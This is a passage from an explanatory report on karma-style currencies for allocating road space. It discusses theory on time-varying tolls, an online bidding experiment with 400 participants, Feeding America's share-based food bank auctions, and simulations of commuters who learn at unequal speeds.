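CARMA's proofs cover a single bottleneck, but for money tolls there is now a theory for whole networks where traffic changes over time. Earlier results, such as those of Cole and colleagues, assume that traffic flow is constant. In *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026) study which changing traffic patterns tolls can produce when each road's toll can vary over time but is the same for all drivers at any given moment.

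When everyone is heading for the same place, such as a business district, and every road takes some time to drive even when empty, tolls can produce a traffic pattern if and only if no traffic in it leaves the destination again. A toll can only add to the cost of driving, so it gives people who have arrived no reason to set off on a loop. The result covers drivers who start from different places and value time differently, provided that the traffic lasts for a limited period.

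When drivers have different destinations, the test is harder. Graf and colleagues fix the travel times that the desired pattern would produce on each road at each moment, and treat the amount of traffic in the pattern as a quota. They look for the assignment of drivers to routes with the lowest total cost to the drivers within these quotas. Under a technical condition, tolls can produce the pattern if and only if one of these lowest-cost assignments does. As with constant traffic, the tolls are the shadow prices of the quotas, but now each road has a price for every moment.

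Graf and colleagues credit Frascaria and Olver with a related result for commuters who are all alike and choose when to leave, as in Vickrey's model. On a network with one origin and one destination, tolls can then produce the rush hour with the lowest overall cost. These theorems show that suitable tolls exist, but an authority would still need detailed information about traffic and drivers to calculate them. CARMA instead finds the price of each slot from the bids, but it covers only one bridge.

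## How people used karma in an experiment and shares in US food banks

Karma schemes rely on people bidding well with a currency they have never used. The results for junctions and the morning rush come from calculations and simulations in which drivers bid perfectly. Evidence about real people comes from an online experiment, in which Elokda and colleagues had 400 people bid karma, and from a network of US food banks that has used a similar currency since 2005.

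### Four hundred people and fifty rounds

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They played in groups of 20, and each started with 9 units of karma. After five practice rounds, they played 50 that counted. In each round, the computer paired everyone with a random, anonymous opponent and showed each person how urgent their own need was. Everyone then had ten seconds to enter a bid no larger than their karma balance.

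As in the example with three cars, winning bids went into a pot that the whole group shared, and balances were capped at 18 units. The winner added their urgency to their score, while the loser scored nothing. Participants got $1.50 plus a bonus based on their score. Elokda and colleagues set the bonus at about $1 for random play and $10 for serious play. Participants who stayed to the end earned $9.61 on average.

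In half the groups, urgency was 5 in half of the rounds and 1 in the rest. In the other groups, it was 9 in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest, so urgency averaged 3 in both patterns. People in some groups could bid any whole number up to their balance, while people in others could bid only nothing or half their balance. According to the equilibrium theory of karma, the simpler scheme loses almost nothing if everyone bids optimally. Five groups played each of the four combinations of urgency pattern and bidding scheme.

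If a coin toss settled every meeting, the winner would add 3 points on average. If the more urgent person always won, the winner would add 4 points on average in the first pattern, a gain of 33 percent, because at least one person is urgent in three meetings out of four. In the second pattern, the gain would be 50 percent. Equilibrium bidding would achieve nearly all of these gains.

### Small gains for most people

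| Urgency pattern | Bids allowed | Average gain over a coin toss | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in half of rounds | Any amount | 5% | 33% |
| 5 in half of rounds | Nothing or half the balance | 5% | 33% |
| 9 in a quarter of rounds | Any amount | 8% | 50% |
| 9 in a quarter of rounds | Nothing or half the balance | 11% | 50% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than a coin toss, but on average they got only 15 to 21 percent of the possible gain. Elokda and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that karma would come within 10 percent of the most efficient allocation, but total scores fell more than 20 percent short. The two bidding schemes did about equally well, and there was weak evidence that people gained more when urgency was rare and high.

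Elokda and colleagues report that 90 percent of participants did better than under random allocation. They ranked people by how their score compared with what a coin toss would have given them on average, then compared each tenth of the ranking with the same tenth in simulated coin tosses. The top nine tenths did better than their counterparts, but fewer than 90 percent of people beat their own expected score. In the third-lowest tenth, the median participant scored 2 percent below it, compared with 13 percent below under coin tossing.

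The median participant in the lowest tenth scored 52 percent below the expected score, compared with 34 percent below under coin tossing. Most of the 23 people who stopped responding were in this tenth, because the computer bid zero for them from then on. Without them, the lowest tenth did about as well as under coin tossing, and the groups' average gains rose to between 10 and 15 percent. But part of those gains came from the dropouts, who gave way to the remaining players in almost every meeting.

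The most common mistake was bidding too much when urgency was low. The median bid was 3 units in those rounds and only 4 in urgent ones, though an urgent round was worth five or nine times as much. The most successful tenth of participants bid much as patient people should under the theory. The least successful tenth bid nearly the same amount whatever their urgency.

People whose bids were on average less than one unit from the equilibrium bid got almost the full theoretical gain. Those about two units off got roughly half of it, and the gains disappeared at errors of three to four units. Only 29 of the 400 participants were within one unit. Nearly half were two to three units off, which is a lot for someone with 9 units to spend.

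Despite these errors, the spread of karma balances was changing about as little from round to round within five rounds as in simulations of perfect bidders. Equilibrium theory assumes this kind of stability.

### How far the experiment reaches

Elokda and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because the participants had no training. When they ran the game with 28 graduate students from a game theory class, the median gain was 37 percent, compared with 13 percent for online participants under the same rules. This suggests that practice or training helps, but few commuters have studied game theory. Some drivers may also try less hard than the online participants, who lost all their pay if they dropped out.

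The game was also simpler than real driving. It gave each person's urgency as a number, whereas a driver has to judge whether today's trip matters more than next week's. Everybody in a group had the same urgency pattern, and the session lasted about 40 minutes, too short for people to join, leave or forget about their balance. Bids decided only who won, so the experiment can't show whether karma would persuade people to set off earlier or take another road.

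The benchmark, a coin toss, was also weak because it ignores urgency. Strict turn-taking ignores urgency too, and it did worse than karma for 80 percent of the ranking. The experiment did not include a toll with a refund, under which participants would have had to decide only whether a posted price was worth paying.

Some evidence suggests that people find a fixed price easier than an auction. Elokda and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm gave people 20 tokens to use over 40 rounds. Each claim cost one token, so people had to decide only when to make one, and they came close to the best possible result. However, the experimenters knew that people's needs were urgent half the time and issued exactly the right number of tokens. When Elokda and colleagues simulated a similar scheme with about half or twice the right number, ideal players got about half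 of the possible gain.

### Food banks that bid for truckloads

Feeding America is a nonprofit that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each truckload to the food bank at the head of a queue, and that food bank had four to six hours to answer. The order depended on how much food each had received relative to the number of poor people in its area, and refusing a load counted the same as accepting it. Feeding America didn't know what the food banks already had in stock, and once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which had a warehouse full of them.

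Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, describes the replacement, the Choice System, which he helped to design. Food banks bid in a currency called shares, which they can't buy, sell for money or use for anything else. The designers avoided real money because food banks in wealthy areas can raise more of it. On a typical weekday:

1. Food banks look at the available truckloads online and send sealed bids before auctions at noon and 4 p.m.
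2. The highest bidder for each load wins it and pays the bid in shares.
3. At midnight, Feeding America hands out all the shares spent that day, in proportion to each food bank's measured need.

If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 1 percent of the total need gets 100 of them back. Food banks can save shares, but one that holds 200,000 receives no more until it spends some. When the supply of food grows by 5 percent, Feeding America raises the number of shares by 5 percent to keep prices steady. Food banks can bid as low as minus 2,000 shares for loads that nobody wants, which means they receive shares for taking the food. They can also auction their own food and keep most of the proceeds.

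Many food bank directors distrusted markets and feared that the large food banks would beat the small ones. Sealed bids were one answer to this, since a large food bank could otherwise have had an employee watch the auction and outbid others at the last second. The committee added four more safeguards:

| Safeguard | Purpose | How much food banks used it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-free credit for food banks with below-median need, which are mostly small | To let them buy loads that cost more than their balance | About 11% of winning bids from 2008 to 2011 |
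| Joint bids | To let several food banks split a truckload | 1.2 to 2% of winning bids |
| Bidding by Feeding America staff | To help food banks that find bidding difficult | Only when directors were on vacation |
| A committee that can grant extra shares | To help in hardship that the need formula misses | Never |

A food bank that borrows must use at least half of its nightly shares to repay the debt. Prendergast takes the lack of appeals as a strong sign that small food banks have not suffered.

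### What the shares achieved

Under the queue, every food bank got about the same amount of food per client. Prendergast (2022) found in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that under the Choice System, small food banks took 72 percent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. He estimated that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or $115 million a year, and that shorter journeys saved another $16 million. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds a year, starting soon after the change, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

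The gains came from differences that Feeding America could not see. Food banks would give up 49 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of cereal, because most already had plenty of produce. Those with good local donors bought small amounts of expensive food or left their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. Much of the benefit came from food banks filling whatever gaps they had that month.

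In *Choice by Design*, Altmann made a separate estimate from bids placed between 2014 and 2017, modeling each food bank's changing stocks and simulating the old queue for comparison. He estimated that the Choice System benefited food banks as much as 32.7 percent more food would have. On average 87.9 percent of food banks were better off, and the gains had almost no relation to measured need. The rest had often done well under the queue by accepting food that others refused, but their losses were too uncertain for Altmann to say that any particular food bank was worse off.

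In his simulations, about 48 percent of the gain came from auctioning many loads at once, which let food banks see everything on offer before choosing. Another 36 percent came from letting them show how much they wanted a load, and the rest came from offering each load to every food bank.

Shares can't increase the supply of food when food banks all need the same thing. According to Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025), food banks across the country were looking for baby formula in November 2025 because a government shutdown had disrupted the programs that supply it. A food bank in Missouri won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but on the same day lost the formula to one in New York, which bid 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account.

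### From food banks to commuters

The Choice System has run for two decades with the central rule of a karma scheme, and its designers solved some problems that a road operator would also face. The limit of 200,000 shares prevents hoarding, as a cap on karma would. The number of shares changes with the food supply, just as the amount of karma could change when drivers join or leave. Food banks with greater need receive more shares, as emergency carers could receive more karma. But Feeding America can measure poverty from public statistics, while a road operator has no such figures on whose journeys matter most.

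Credit could be useful on roads, where a driver who has run out of karma can't bid. A small loan, repaid from half of the driver's daily shares, would help with a second emergency in the same week. The operator would have to prevent people from borrowing and then opening a new account to avoid repaying. Feeding America doesn't have this problem because it has only some 200 members, all of them known.

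Prendergast gives two main reasons why the currency worked. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that finds nothing suitable today won't have to wait long. Food banks also expect to keep taking part indefinitely, so it makes sense for them to save. Regular commuters meet both conditions, since they can use the road every morning, but tourists and people about to move away do not.

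Waiting is also easier for a food bank. It can store pasta for a month and get about three quarters of its food from other sources, but a driver who is late for a shift needs the fast lane that day. The food auctions involve no congestion. Someone at each food bank checks the offers as part of their job and has at least two hours to decide, while a commuter may have to bid before breakfast. Food banks share a charitable purpose, which gives them more reason than drivers to be considerate, and Altmann considers collusion between them highly unlikely.

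### When some people learn faster

If some people learn to bid well sooner than others, a scheme that treats everyone alike could still favor them. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, studied a related problem, in which commuters adapt to a new transport link at different speeds. There were no bids or tolls in their simulations. Each of 200 simulated commuters kept an estimate Q of how good each route was and revised it after every trip:

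$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(a')-Q(a)\right].$$

Here a is the route just taken, r is the negative of the travel time, and γ is the weight on future trips. The learning rate α sets how much one trip changes the estimate. Commuters usually took the route with the best estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as time went on.

In the first network, commuters started from two places, half from each, and all traveled to the same destination. Adding an instant link between the routes raised the equilibrium travel time from 1.5 to 2 units, an example of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone slower. Neither group had a lasting advantage when both learned at the same rate, but when one learned up to five times as fast as the other, the faster group's trips stayed shorter, although total delay was about the same.

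The second network was a simplified Amsterdam metro. At equilibrium, a trip to the central station from the west took 27 minutes longer than one from the east before the North–South line opened, 13.75 minutes longer afterwards, and 4.5 minutes longer with a possible future link. These results did not always hold when commuters learned at different speeds. With the North–South line, western commuters did worse than at equilibrium when eastern commuters learned faster. With the future link, commuters sometimes never reached equilibrium, and the waste and unequal travel times persisted.

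These effects were small compared with the benefit of the North–South line, which still roughly halved the gap between west and east. Michailidis and colleagues did not measure the differences in learning in commuters. They assumed them from research showing that people in poor neighborhoods explore their cities less and that wealthier people are more willing to take risks.

A karma scheme could have the same problem, because better bidders get more out of the same income. Suppose every driver receives 300 units over 100 days. A driver who has learned to win with bids of 5 enters the fast lane 60 times, while one who bids 6 to be safe enters only 50 times. Since the lane has a fixed number of places, the skilled bidder's extra trips leave fewer for other drivers.

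The experiment offers some evidence of this. The better-scoring half of participants gained 24 to 32 percent over a coin toss, while the other half did about as well as the lower half would have with coin tosses. Some of that difference was luck, and the skilled bidders did little harm to the rest. But participants as a whole scored no better in the last 25 rounds than in the first 25, so there was no sign that poor bidders were catching up.

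An operator can reduce skilled bidders' advantage by simplifying the decision. With fixed prices, as in the two-road currency of Salazar and colleagues, drivers only have to choose their days. If every winner pays the lowest winning bid, nobody loses karma by bidding a little too high. The food bank committee considered a similar rule, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, but chose "you pay what you bid" because it was clearer. In the experiment, limiting bids to nothing or half the balance made opponents' bids more predictable, but it didn't protect weak bidders, because gains fell faster with each unit of error than when people could bid any amount.

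Practice and information should also help. Food banks practised on a demonstration version of the auction for three months before the first real one, and their website shows past prices for similar loads, according to a 2016 working paper by Prendergast. Michailidis and colleagues recommend introducing new links in stages and sending travel information to the people who adapt slowly.

Elokda and colleagues also suggest letting a program place the bid once a person says that a trip is urgent. Researchers already study how bidders can learn to pace their spending in karma auctions, for example in *To Spend or to Gain* (2025). The operator would need to give everyone the same program, because if companies sold better ones, wealthier drivers could buy an advantage in a scheme meant to keep money out.
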